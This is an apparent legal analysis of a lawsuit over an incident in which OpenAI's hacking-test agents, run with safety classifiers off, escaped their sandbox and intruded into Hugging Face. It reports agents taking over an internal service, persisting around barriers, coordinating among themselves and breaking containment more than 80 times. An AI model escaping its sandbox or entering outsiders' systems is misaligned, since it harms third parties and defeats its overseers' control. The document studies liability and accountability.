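In *The Phantom Agent* (2026), Daniel Gervais and John Nay disagree with the premise. They cite Ayres and Balkin as an example of what they call "metaphysical denial", the view that AI has no mental states and that responsibility must therefore always lead back to a human. They reply that courts have never needed to look inside a mind, since courts infer intent from behaviour and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay would let a court treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular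 legal purpose, depending on factors such as how independently the system acted, how persistently it pursued its goal and how risky the setting was. They would still make the company answer for that conduct, and they reject legal personhood for AI, partly because it could shift blame away from the people in control.

The two proposals are closer in practice than that criticism suggests, since both hold the company responsible and both allow courts to ascribe intentions to software. They differ more over evidence. Gervais and Nay would count the July agents' persistence and changes of tactics as reasons to treat the attack as intentional, whereas Ayres and Balkin could presume intent without studying the agents.

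In a paper dated May 2026, two months before the hack, Gervais and Nay tested agents' persistence. In 50 trials, they told an agent to build a small web service with a login system while missing software, blocked permissions and corrupted settings kept disrupting the work. The agents changed their methods, and some gave up, but none switched to a different goal. The task was harmless, so the result does not show that agents will break the law to finish a job. It does give developers more reason to expect that an agent that meets a barrier will look for a way around it.

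Gervais and Nay are more cautious about crimes. They decline to attribute a guilty mind to software, because punishment presupposes someone who can be blamed. They would focus on the decision to deploy the system, and argue that releasing a powerful system into a high-risk setting without adequate safeguards may be reckless even if nobody foresaw the exact harm. LASST's suit is civil, but it relies on a criminal offence, and courts normally interpret a statute the same way in civil and criminal cases. Their paper is therefore more useful to LASST for criticising OpenAI's decisions than for using the agents' awareness as proof of knowledge.

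They also suggest that a company may be willfully blind if it deliberately doesn't test how its system behaves under stress. That description doesn't fit OpenAI well, because it was running a demanding test at the time. However, the test measured how well the agents could hack, not whether they would stay inside the sandbox.

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that developers should design agents to obey the law. Porcaro, in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, compares advanced AI to activities such as blasting, for which the law can impose liability without proof of fault. Neither proposal would change what "knowingly" means in the CDAFA.

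### Why the decision about safeguards matters

All these theories deal with the difficulty of finding a human responsible for an AI's conduct. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan explains that corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have held legal personality, but have always acted through human officeholders whom a court could question or replace. An AI agent acts without legal status, and sometimes without an identifiable human responsible for it.

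Early legal commentary on the hack ran into the same problem. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* notes that the main US federal anti-hacking law requires intent, and that no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* suggests that Britain's 1990 computer crime law may not cover OpenAI's conduct if the company was negligent or reckless in how it designed, contained or deployed the system.

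In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* (2026), Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, looks for the human decision before the break-in. She argues that OpenAI benefits from the story that its models were too capable to contain, because it turns a failure of control into an advertisement. In her account, the company "disabled its own safeguards, misconfigured its own containment" and exposed an outsider to harm, with "no clear liability". She quotes Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits, who called the incident "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

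Klonick goes too far when she concludes that the models escaped because "someone left the door open", since they got out through a previously unknown flaw. She was writing in July, before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports. Her main point still holds, and the reports strengthen it in one respect by showing that OpenAI restarted the test after agents had taken over Artifactory once.

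LASST can likewise base its argument on OpenAI's decision about safeguards, without proving that an agent knew or intended anything. Whitmer told Lotz he wanted legal mechanisms to "tie these harms back to a responsible human" or company.

Gervais and Nay compare AI with animals, whose behaviour can also seem purposeful. Suppose a man takes the muzzle off his guard dog to test its bite in a fenced yard, and the dog jumps the fence and bites a neighbour. A court would ask what the owner knew about the dog and the fence, and why he took off the muzzle, without needing to decide whether the dog knew that biting the neighbour was wrong.

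The same reasoning helps LASST show that OpenAI caused the access to Hugging Face. OpenAI removed or omitted safeguards and put the agents to work, and AB 316 prevents it from arguing that the agents' own choices relieve it of responsibility. LASST must still prove that OpenAI knew for the CDAFA claim. The decision about safeguards helps LASST more under the "unfair" branch of the UCL, which does not require that knowledge.

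## Negligence and recklessness

LASST does not appear to have sued for negligence. Lotz, Constantin and Bot Mutiny all describe a case under the UCL alone, based partly on the CDAFA and partly on a claim of unfairness. The state accuses OpenAI of putting the public at risk, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Its suit relies on the UCL and on Civil Code section 3494, which lets public bodies act against a public nuisance. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its three co-plaintiffs also sued under the UCL.

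The allegation about safeguards would fit a negligence claim better than a CDAFA claim, because negligence does not require proof that anyone at OpenAI knew of the break-in. The plaintiff would have to prove that OpenAI owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm of a kind the law compensates.

Hugging Face is the most likely plaintiff. Whitmer told *WIRED* that he thought there were "structural reasons" for its inaction, according to Bot Mutiny. The owners of the accounts that agents entered on four other services could also sue if they suffered a loss. LASST could hardly sue, because it lost staff time by choosing to brief people about the hack, and no California court has recognised a duty to protect an advocacy group's staff time.

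### Duty

Section 1714 of the Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. Courts make exceptions to that general duty only for clear reasons of policy. In *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), the California Supreme Court listed the factors they consider: the foreseeability of the harm, the certainty that the plaintiff was injured, the closeness of the connection between the conduct and the injury, moral blame, the prevention of future harm, the burden on the defendant and the community, and the availability of insurance. In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery Company* (2011), the same court explained that judges should apply these factors to a whole category of conduct, not to the details of one accident. The category here might be testing the hacking skill of AI agents on machines with some route to the internet.

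Foreseeability favours a duty. OpenAI built network controls because it expected agents to try to get out, and the California Attorney General alleges that the company has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Moral blame also favours a duty, since OpenAI knew which safeguards were off and outsiders did not. The factor that most helps OpenAI is the burden on the community, because a developer that fears a lawsuit after every escape might test less and release models whose abilities it does not understand. But a duty of reasonable care would make OpenAI liable only for escapes caused by its own carelessness.

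OpenAI could add that people generally have no duty to control what others do. The California Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975). A radio station had offered a prize to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey, and two teenagers racing to reach him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The court upheld a verdict against the station because its contest had created the danger. OpenAI likewise created the danger by giving agents skilled at hacking a score to maximize. Its argument is weaker than the station's because the teenagers were legally separate people and the agents are not.

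### Breach

A company can deliberately switch off a safeguard and still be careful if other precautions make up for it. For example, a laboratory might turn off the sprinklers to measure how fast a sofa burns, but run the test in a concrete room with a fire crew standing by. The laboratory would be careless if it ran the same test in an ordinary office, or if it knew that smoke from the last test had leaked into the flats next door and had done too little about it.

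OpenAI left its classifiers off to measure what its models could do, and relied on isolation to protect everyone else. A jury deciding whether that was careless would have to consider the whole arrangement, including how skilled the agents were and what OpenAI had learned about its sandbox by 7 July.

Judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a federal case about an unattended barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. Under the formula, a defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L. If the precaution would only reduce the risk, its burden is compared with the harm it would prevent on average. California judges instead instruct juries to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation, though the likelihood of harm,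 its severity and the burden of avoiding it all bear on the answer.

#### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company plans a round of hacking tests with its filters off. If agents escape, outsiders will lose $20 million on average. A second barrier would cost the company $500,000, including the cost of delay, and would stop nine out of ten escapes.

The company cannot be sure how good its sandbox is. It reasonably estimates a 95% chance that the sandbox is sound, in which case agents escape in one round out of 200, and a 5% chance that it is leaky, in which case they escape in one round out of five. The overall chance of an escape is therefore 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 1.5%. The average harm is $295,000 a round, and the barrier would prevent about $266,000 of it. Since the barrier costs more than that, the company may reasonably go without it.

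Then agents escape. An escape is 40 times as likely from a leaky sandbox as from a sound one, so the company should now put the chance that its sandbox is leaky at about 68%. The chance of another escape in the next round rises to nearly 14%, and the barrier would prevent about $2.5 million of harm, almost five times its cost. The agents' skill and the barrier's cost haven't changed; the estimates rose because the escape warned the company that its sandbox might be leaky.

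A repair before the next round changes the result again, depending on how much of the risk it removes.

| Situation before the next round | Chance of an escape | Average harm the barrier would prevent | Is the $500,000 barrier worth its cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No known escape | 1.5% | $266,000 | No |
| Known escape, no repair | 13.7% | $2.47 million | Yes |
| Known escape, repair removes half the risk | 6.9% | $1.23 million | Yes |
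| Known escape, repair removes nine-tenths of the risk | 1.4% | $247,000 | No |

With these numbers, the company can do without the barrier only if it has good reason to think the repair removed at least 80% of the risk. Its sincere belief in the repair would be a good answer to a charge of willful blindness, but here the belief also has to be reasonable.

The formula also applies to cheap precautions. Suppose the company could spend $1,000 on writing and testing an instruction to leave other people's systems alone, and the instruction would prevent only one escape in ten. Even at the level of risk expected before the first escape, it would save outsiders $29,500 on average, so leaving it out would be careless from the start.

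#### Applying the test to OpenAI

OpenAI repaired Artifactory before restarting the tests on 7 July, but still relied on it. A plaintiff would argue that no careful company could think the repair had removed most of the risk. OpenAI could reply that the June takeover had affected only its own systems, so harm to outsiders seemed less likely than another escape.

OpenAI could also argue that the likely loss was small. Porcaro, a law professor at Duke, called the data compromise reported by late July "fairly benign". But a jury has to judge the risk as it looked on 7 July, when nobody could know that the agents would mostly look for information about a test. Agents able to take over production servers could have done much more damage.

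A simpler criticism is that the instruction was missing. OpenAI measured the effect of its Codex system prompt only after the hack, so it did not have that result in July. But a reasonable guess that a precaution will help is enough to justify taking it when it has almost no downside.

A company can follow common practice and still be negligent, so OpenAI cannot settle the question by pointing out that other developers also test without filters. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand found tugboats unfit for sea because they lacked working radios that would have warned of a storm, although most tug owners had not yet installed radios.

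In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) compare OpenAI's warnings with its responses over 64 days. They argue that OpenAI's technical and operational safeguards failed in conventional ways, and that investigators who begin by asking why the models misbehaved risk building OpenAI's defence for it. Comparing warnings with responses suits negligence well, because a jury can judge how a company responded to an alarm without understanding how a model reasons.

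Nguyen and colleagues' chronology overstates one of the warnings. Under 27 June, it lists roughly 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, but those figures describe the board that agents built after the restart. The staff who let the test continue in June had much less evidence of a problem. Nguyen and colleagues also note that OpenAI did not shut down the research models until 23 July, three days after confirming their involvement, and found one version still running on 29 July. Those delays look careless, but they came too late to have caused the attack on Hugging Face.

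Porcaro doubts that negligence suits this kind of case, because judges and juries might have to decipher cutting-edge research to decide what care was reasonable. He would prefer strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. His concern is sound if the dispute is about how strong a sandbox for hacking agents should be. It matters less for the restart, since most jurors could judge whether two days of repairs were enough after a known takeover.

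### Causation

A plaintiff suing for negligence in California has to show that the defendant's carelessness was a substantial factor in causing the harm. This normally means the harm would not have happened without the carelessness, so the plaintiff must first say what was careless.

The absence of the classifiers is a weak basis for a charge of negligence, because they would have prevented the hack only by stopping the test. If it was reasonable for OpenAI to leave them off, doing so was not careless, however much it contributed to the hack.

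The restart looks more promising for the plaintiff, since the July attack would not have happened when it did if OpenAI had kept the tests suspended. But if OpenAI had waited a month and then run them the same way, it might only have delayed the attack. The plaintiff would have to show that a careful company would have used the pause to add an effective safeguard. The plaintiff's best evidence may be OpenAI's later trial of the Codex reviewer on transcripts from the incident.

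OpenAI could also blame others, such as JFrog. But an accident can have several substantial causes, and another party's mistake usually relieves a defendant of responsibility only if the mistake was unforeseeable. OpenAI would have trouble arguing that it couldn't foresee its agents finding weaknesses, because it was testing whether they could find and exploit them.

### Damage

Damage could be the hardest element for Hugging Face to prove. ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) lists the intrusions that LASST alleges. They are serious, but none is clearly physical damage to property, and the money Hugging Face spent investigating them looks like a purely financial loss.

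California limits recovery for such losses in negligence. *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) arose from a gas storage facility's leak, which lasted about four months and drove thousands of people from their homes near Los Angeles. Local businesses sued for the income they lost when their customers left. The California Supreme Court held that they could not recover, because they had suffered no injury or property damage. It was concerned that financial losses spread from an accident with no obvious limit.

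The court kept an exception for plaintiffs who have a special relationship with the defendant, usually because the defendant was carrying out a transaction meant to benefit them. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), for example, the court let an airport restaurant sue a contractor over business it lost because his work on the building was late. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, but it ran the hacking test for its own purposes, so the exception would be difficult to use.

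Hugging Face would do better to argue that the court's concern does not apply to it. It was a single, identifiable victim whose own machines the agents entered, unlike a shop that lost walk-in customers. The concern would be much greater if Hugging Face's users sued, since more than 18 million developers use the platform, according to Nguyen and colleagues.

Hugging Face could also argue that the agents damaged its property when they altered a private code repository. The law on this is unsettled. In *Ward General Insurance Services v. Employers Fire Insurance Company* (2003), a California appeal court held that a business's loss of a database was not a "direct physical loss" under its insurance policy. That case was about the wording of a contract, but OpenAI would probably cite it. Hugging Face would have a better argument if it had to take machines out of service and rebuild them.

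The CDAFA avoids this difficulty by letting the owner of a computer recover the reasonable cost of checking whether an intruder altered or damaged it. Much of what Hugging Face spent probably went to such checks. But a CDAFA claim requires proof of knowledge, which a negligence claim does not. Hugging Face could bring both claims, though it might recover nothing for negligence. Porcaro concedes that strict liability might not help either, because courts have traditionally reserved it for activities that threaten physical harm.

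### From carelessness to conscious disregard

Ordinary negligence covers honest mistakes that a careful person would not have made. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), a case about a disabled girl who drowned at a city-run summer camp, the California Supreme Court defined gross negligence as a lack of "even scant care" or an extreme departure from ordinary standards. Her mother had signed a form releasing the city from liability, but the court held that such a form could not excuse gross negligence. The distinction could matter to Hugging Face if its contract with OpenAI limits what either can recover from the other.

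OpenAI took some care by making repairs before the restart. A plaintiff would therefore have to argue that relying on the same service again was an extreme departure from what a careful developer would do. Reasonable jurors could disagree about whether it was.

A defendant is reckless if they are actually aware of a serious and unjustified risk and go ahead anyway. In *Delaney v. Baker* (1999), a case about a nursing home patient who died with severe bedsores, the California Supreme Court described recklessness as "deliberate disregard" of a high probability of injury. In the worked example, a company that never thinks about what the first escape means is negligent. If its managers calculate a 14% chance of another escape and go ahead to save $500,000, they are much closer to recklessness. Their lawyers would argue that 14% is not a high probability.

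Punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant, require still more. Under Civil Code section 3294, the plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes "despicable conduct" carried on with a "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's rights or safety. When the defendant is a company, an officer, director or managing agent must have committed, authorised or approved the conduct. In *White v. Ultramar* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that only employees with real authority over company policy are managing agents. The on-call staff who let the June test continue probably would not meet that definition, but the person who approved the July restart might.

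LASST cannot obtain punitive damages, because the UCL does not provide for damages. Hugging Face could obtain punitive damages in a negligence case if it proved conscious disregard, or under the CDAFA if it proved a willful violation with malice.

A written risk assessment by OpenAI could therefore help either side. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), an appeal court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a Ford Pinto that caught fire after a collision. The evidence showed that Ford's managers knew from crash tests that the fuel system was dangerous and decided against inexpensive fixes. If OpenAI considered the danger to outsiders and concluded, on good grounds, that its controls were adequate, the assessment would be evidence of care. If OpenAI expected outsiders to be hurt and went ahead to keep to a schedule, the assessment could support punitive damages.

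Nguyen and colleagues write that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. If any of them told managers before 7 July that the test could endanger outsiders, a plaintiff would have much better evidence of recklessness. A complaint made after the hack would not show what managers knew beforehand.

#### Where each version of the allegation falls

The narrowest version of the allegation is that OpenAI ran its hacking tests without classifiers. That would be negligent only if the remaining protections were too weak to make up for the missing classifiers.

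Lotz adds that OpenAI gave its unguarded agents tasks they could not solve as intended. This is a better negligence claim, because combining such tasks with a lack of safeguards made an escape more likely. It would support recklessness only if someone at OpenAI recognised the danger of that combination, and OpenAI does not seem to have set impossible tasks on purpose.

According to Law360's summary, OpenAI knew that its agents were "running amok". That would be recklessness if the people who knew also understood that outsiders were in serious danger. If they thought the agents were misusing only OpenAI's own systems, it might be no more than negligence towards outsiders.

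The California Attorney General alleges something close to recklessness, although a nuisance claim does not appear to require it. The state says OpenAI broke its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were "insufficient to contain" its models. It also says OpenAI admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These cases would be strong evidence of recklessness if managers had known of many of them before the restart, but much weaker evidence if OpenAI found most of them when it searched its records afterwards.

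LASST's claim of actual knowledge or willful blindness goes beyond recklessness and is the most serious version of the allegation.

### The "unfair" branch of the UCL

LASST can argue that OpenAI's practices were unfair without proving knowledge or recklessness. California's appeal courts disagree about what "unfair" means when the plaintiff is not a business competitor, and the state's Supreme Court has not settled the question. Under one test, a judge weighs the harm to the victims against the usefulness of the defendant's conduct. Another requires the plaintiff to connect the unfairness to a policy in a specific law. A third, borrowed from federal consumer law, requires a substantial injury that people could not reasonably have avoided and that the conduct's benefits do not outweigh.

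The balancing test suits LASST best because it resembles the cost-benefit test for negligence but lacks the rule against recovering financial losses. LASST could also satisfy the second test by pointing to the CDAFA, in which the Legislature declared that protecting computers and data is vital. OpenAI would answer that LASST should not be able to use the policy behind the CDAFA to get around the word "knowingly" in the statute. Under the third test, OpenAI could say that Hugging Face might have avoided the injury by fixing its own flaws, though that is harsh to expect of a company facing hundreds of coordinated agents.

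LASST's main argument about unfairness seems to be that OpenAI creates a danger and then tells everyone else to spend money on defending themselves. According to Lotz, the complaint objects to "OpenAI's insistence on externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making", and alludes to a letter in which OpenAI and other technology companies urged organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority. The California Attorney General similarly argues that the public should not have to pay for protection from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

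In the worked example, the company saves $500,000 by restarting without the barrier or a repair, which causes outsiders about $2.5 million of additional harm on average. A damages award could shift that cost back to the company. But under the *Gas Leak* rule, a victim with purely financial losses might not recover them in negligence, and the company would then have little financial reason to buy the barrier. This lends some substance to LASST's argument about "externalizing".

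OpenAI can reply that its tests also benefit outsiders, because the results help it tell defenders what to prepare for as well as protect its own models. Nguyen and colleagues report that OpenAI's researchers, speaking about the incident at the Black Hat security conference, warned that attackers would soon deploy groups of agents on purpose. The researchers advised defenders to work harder than their adversaries to find vulnerabilities in their own systems. That advice is useful because criminals will act whether or not OpenAI has finished improving its sandbox.

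A judge should count that benefit, but only to the extent that safer testing would have reduced it. A second barrier around the sandbox would have delayed the results without making them less informative, and how much the delay mattered depends on the model. OpenAI was already offering GPT-5.6 Sol to customers, so it urgently needed to know what that model could do. It never meant to release the prototype, so it could more easily have waited to test it.

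OpenAI could also cite *Klein v. Earth Elements* (1997), in which an appeal court rejected a UCL claim against a company that had unintentionally distributed contaminated pet food. OpenAI did not intend the hack either. LASST would answer that it is challenging OpenAI's way of running tests, which the company chose and repeated, and not only the accident that followed.

### OpenAI's repairs as evidence of fault

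Section 1151 of the Evidence Code would keep a negligence plaintiff from using the changes OpenAI made after the hack as evidence that it should have made them earlier. Without that rule, a company might put off repairs for fear that they would be used against it in court.

The rule might not protect OpenAI from every claim. *Ault v. International Harvester Company* (1974) was a product liability case about a gearbox that the manufacturer later made from a stronger metal. The California Supreme Court held that section 1151 does not apply to strict liability, because the plaintiff does not have to prove culpable conduct. LASST could argue by analogy that the "unfair" branch does not require culpability either. OpenAI would answer that calling a practice unfair is itself a judgement of fault, and that *Ault* concerned manufacturers of defective products.

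Section 1151 covers precautions, so it may not cover everything OpenAI learned afterwards. Because the experiment with the Codex system prompt was a measurement rather than a repair, a plaintiff could offer it to show that an easy precaution would have worked. OpenAI could object that the experiment was part of the repair effort, and that a result from August is weak evidence of what a careful company would have known in July.

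## Whether a court will test the allegation

OpenAI says it left safeguards off to measure what its models could do. A court can compare that explanation with the company's internal records only if LASST's suit lasts long enough, and LASST could lose earlier for reasons unrelated to safeguards.

By early December 2026, no news outlet appeared to have reported a formal response from OpenAI, an attempt to move the case, or a ruling. The case has not necessarily stalled, because OpenAI's response may not be due until late January 2027. A plaintiff in California has 60 days to deliver a complaint to the defendant, who then has 30 days to respond. The defendant may respond with a demurrer, a motion arguing that the complaint fails in law even if the facts it alleges are true. The two sides have to discuss a demurrer before the defendant files it, which can add another 30 days.

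The case will probably stay in San Francisco Superior Court. OpenAI has its headquarters in the city, and LASST relies on California law. Federal rules generally stop a company from moving a state-law case to federal court when it is sued in its home state. Two other suits over the hack reached the same court in November, one from four nonprofits and one from the state. The court could assign all three to one judge, who might pause LASST's case while the state's goes ahead.

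### LASST's right to sue

A private plaintiff can sue under the UCL only if it has "lost money or property" as a result of the practice it challenges. California's voters added this requirement in 2004 by passing Proposition 64. Before then, anyone could sue on behalf of the public, and some lawyers used the law to extract settlements from small businesses without having a client who had been harmed. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), a case about locks falsely labelled as made in the United States, the California Supreme Court held that even a trifling economic loss is enough.

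LASST's claimed loss is mainly the staff time it spent on briefings about the hack. Constantin reports that LASST also says it diverted money, which would be easier to prove than staff time if LASST has receipts.

The main precedent in LASST's favour is *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California* (2023). Aetna, a health insurer, had a policy meant to discourage doctors in its network from referring patients to providers outside it. The California Medical Association (CMA), which represents doctors, said the policy interfered with their medical judgement. Its staff spent an estimated 200 to 250 hours responding to the policy, which included investigating it and advising doctors. CMA then sued under the UCL. Two lower courts held that it had no right to sue, but the California Supreme Court disagreed.

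The court held that an organisation loses money or property when it spends resources responding to an unfair practice that threatens its mission. It accepted that staff time has economic value, even if the organisation would have paid the same salaries anyway. But the organisation must act "in furtherance of a bona fide, preexisting mission", and cannot count what it spends on the lawsuit or preparing for it.

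On a simple reading, LASST qualifies, because its mission is older than the hack and it says its staff put other projects aside. Dozens of hours is less than CMA spent, but under *Kwikset* the amount does not matter.

OpenAI could object that briefing people about AI safety is LASST's ordinary work, so LASST lost nothing by doing it. Much the same objection would have applied to CMA, a doctors' association whose ordinary work is advising doctors and defending their interests. The California Supreme Court still let CMA's case continue, because its staff would otherwise have spent the time on something else.

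The comparison with *CMA* is weaker on the threat to the organisation's mission. Aetna's policy put pressure on the doctors CMA represented. OpenAI's agents did nothing to LASST or to anyone it represents, and the hack may have made regulators more willing to listen to LASST. LASST can reply that its mission is to make AI safer, not to attract attention, and that agents escaping from a test are an early example of what it was set up to prevent. That seems a fair description of a threat to its mission, but it extends *CMA* somewhat beyond its facts. Almost any advocacy group could use the same reasoning to sue over almost any event in its field.

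The rule about litigation costs may cause LASST more trouble. LASST is a law group that sued ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role in the hack, so the same research could have served both its briefings and its complaint. If a lawyer spent a day reading OpenAI's technical report and used the notes for both, OpenAI would argue that the day was preparation for the lawsuit. LASST needs records showing that it did a meaningful amount of the work for its briefings and would have done that work even if it hadn't been considering a lawsuit.

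OpenAI could also point out that federal courts have become less willing to let organisations sue on the basis of their own spending. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), medical groups opposed to abortion challenged federal rules on an abortion drug, relying partly on what they had spent on studies and public education. The US Supreme Court held that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" (the right to bring a case). That decision interprets the federal Constitution and does not bind California courts applying the UCL. But the California Supreme Court drew partly on federal cases in *CMA*, so OpenAI could ask it to reconsider that ruling.

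In *CMA*, the California Supreme Court found only that CMA had enough evidence to avoid losing before trial, not that it had proved its loss. LASST should be able to get past a demurrer by alleging the diverted hours. But if its records are thin, it could still lose at summary judgment, when a judge reviews the evidence and ends a case that does not need a trial.

The four nonprofits that sued in November may face the same test but could meet it with different evidence. One of them, according to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's complaint, is Public Citizen, a long-established consumer group. Whitmer is also acting in that suit, so a ruling that LASST lacked standing would not necessarily end his efforts.

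### Why Hugging Face has not sued

Hugging Face would have no such difficulty. As the owner of the computers the agents entered, it could sue under the CDAFA for compensation and an injunction, and the court could order OpenAI to pay Hugging Face's legal fees. Hugging Face has three years to sue from the intrusion, or from discovering the damage if that is later, so it could wait until July 2029.

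Instead of suing, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power and the agents' full execution traces (step-by-step records of what they did). OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*. Delangue wanted the traces as part of what he called "radical transparency", TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reported. The computing power would help Hugging Face's users build defences against cyberattacks.

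In his first interview after the incident, on CNN on 31 July, Delangue said he was having "good conversations" with OpenAI and that it had been a good partner even before the intrusion. In *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, Novak (2026) thought Delangue was hinting that his company was too small to sue the leading AI developers.

Whitmer mentioned "structural reasons" to *WIRED*, in a remark that Bot Mutiny repeats, but did not say what they were. There are several possibilities. OpenAI is a customer of Hugging Face and supplies it with models for cyber defence, and Hugging Face's platform depends on goodwill from the whole industry. In a lawsuit, OpenAI could also demand documents about the weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems that the agents exploited. Hugging Face stores other people's models and data, so it would not want to discuss those weaknesses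 in public. A gift of $100 million in computing power would probably be worth more to Hugging Face than the cost of its investigation, which is the loss it could most easily prove.

Because of Hugging Face's choice, LASST has to make a case about its own staff time before it can argue about OpenAI's safeguards. None of this suggests that Hugging Face thinks OpenAI behaved lawfully.

The traces Hugging Face asked for would not have settled much about those safeguards either, because they record what the agents did, not what OpenAI's staff knew.

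### What a demurrer would decide

If OpenAI files a demurrer, the judge will assume that LASST's factual allegations are true and decide whether they amount to a violation. A ruling for either side would therefore not establish why OpenAI left the classifiers off.

The judge does not have to accept legal conclusions, and OpenAI would probably say that LASST's allegation of knowledge or willful blindness is one, with no facts behind it. *Khoury v. Maly's of California* (1993) would help OpenAI, because the appeal court in that case required UCL plaintiffs to state the supporting facts "with reasonable particularity". LASST would point to the alarm in June, the takeover of Artifactory and the restart. It would add that a plaintiff can hardly describe a defendant's state of mind in detail before seeing any of the defendant's messages. Judges often have some sympathy with that argument.

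Some questions at this stage are purely legal, so the judge could rule on them in deciding a demurrer, without any evidence. They might include what AB 316 covers and whether an agent's understanding can count as its developer's. A ruling on either would affect other AI companies, even if LASST's suit went no further.

OpenAI might not get the suit dismissed by defeating the hacking claim alone. In California, a demurrer to a cause of action fails if any legal theory within it is adequate. If LASST pleaded "unlawful" and "unfair" practices as a single cause of action, the judge must let all of it proceed if the unfairness theory is adequate. If LASST pleaded them separately, OpenAI can challenge each one.

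OpenAI could also ask the judge to stay out of the matter, since California courts sometimes decline to issue UCL injunctions that would make them run a complicated area of policy. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), an appeal court upheld the dismissal of a suit over nursing home staffing, partly because a state agency was better placed to work out how many nursing hours the law required. OpenAI could say that a judge is no better placed to decide how to test an AI agent. But the agency in *Alvarado* already did that job, whereas no California agency licenses hacking tests. An order not to break into other people's computers is also much simpler than a staffing formula, though it would be harder to turn into practical rules for a laboratory.

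If the judge upholds a demurrer, LASST will probably get a chance to rewrite its complaint. It could add what has come out since September, including OpenAI's admission to the California Attorney General that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

### What discovery could reach

LASST can demand documents ten days after serving the complaint, and a demurrer does not automatically pause discovery. OpenAI would probably ask the judge to pause it, or to limit it at first to LASST's right to sue. If the judge limited it, OpenAI could examine LASST's timesheets and win on standing without handing over any documents about its safeguards. This is probably the most likely way for LASST to get past a demurrer and still learn nothing about the safeguards.

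With full discovery, LASST could ask for anything relevant to the subject of the case, including documents that might only lead it to better evidence. That would include the approvals, risk assessments, alert records and staff messages missing from the public record. The approvals for the test's configuration might show whether staff considered leaving some protections on. LASST could also ask for drafts of any risk assessment, and if a draft contained a warning that the final version left out, it could ask why. Alert records could show how long staff spent on each alarm. Messages from 5 to 7 July could show whether the person who approved the restart knew that agents had taken control of Artifactory, or had heard only that it had crashed.

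LASST could also make OpenAI choose a witness to testify for the company on a particular subject, such as the decision to restart. OpenAI would have to prepare the witness with the information reasonably available to it, so the witness, unlike an ordinary employee, could not just say that another team dealt with the matter. That would help because several teams at OpenAI each seem to have known part of what happened. But the testimony would reflect what the company could piece together afterwards, and LASST would still have to show what somebody knew in July.

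The public might see little of the evidence. OpenAI could ask the judge to let only the lawyers and their experts see sensitive documents, and it would have a good argument for restricting any that described a weakness in its systems. Documents that the parties only exchange with each other stay out of public view, but California's court rules make it harder to keep a document secret once a party relies on it at trial or in a motion that could decide the case.

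A settlement could end the case before then. LASST wants OpenAI to change how it develops and tests models, and OpenAI could promise some changes without admitting anything. That might suit both sides, but it would leave the allegation untested. If the case went to trial, a judge would decide it, because the California Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020) that there is no right to a jury in UCL cases.

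### Other routes to the same records

The State of California is better placed than LASST to get the records. It can sue under the UCL without showing that it lost money or property, so the dispute about LASST's staff time cannot arise in its case. The state also started earlier. It announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in the same week that LASST sued, according to *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

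The subpoena seems to have produced little. The California Attorney General describes OpenAI's response as "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state also accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri as saying the company had engaged "constructively" with the office. If the state's description is accurate, OpenAI had handed over no internal messages by mid-November, four months after the restart. LASST should expect at least as much resistance.

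A court would examine the decision about safeguards more directly in the state's suit than in LASST's hacking claim. The state says OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. "Knowingly" describes how OpenAI developed the models, not whether its staff knew about a break-in. To prove its separate claim that OpenAI misled people, the state would have to compare what OpenAI told the public with how it ran its tests, which would require much the same records LASST wants.

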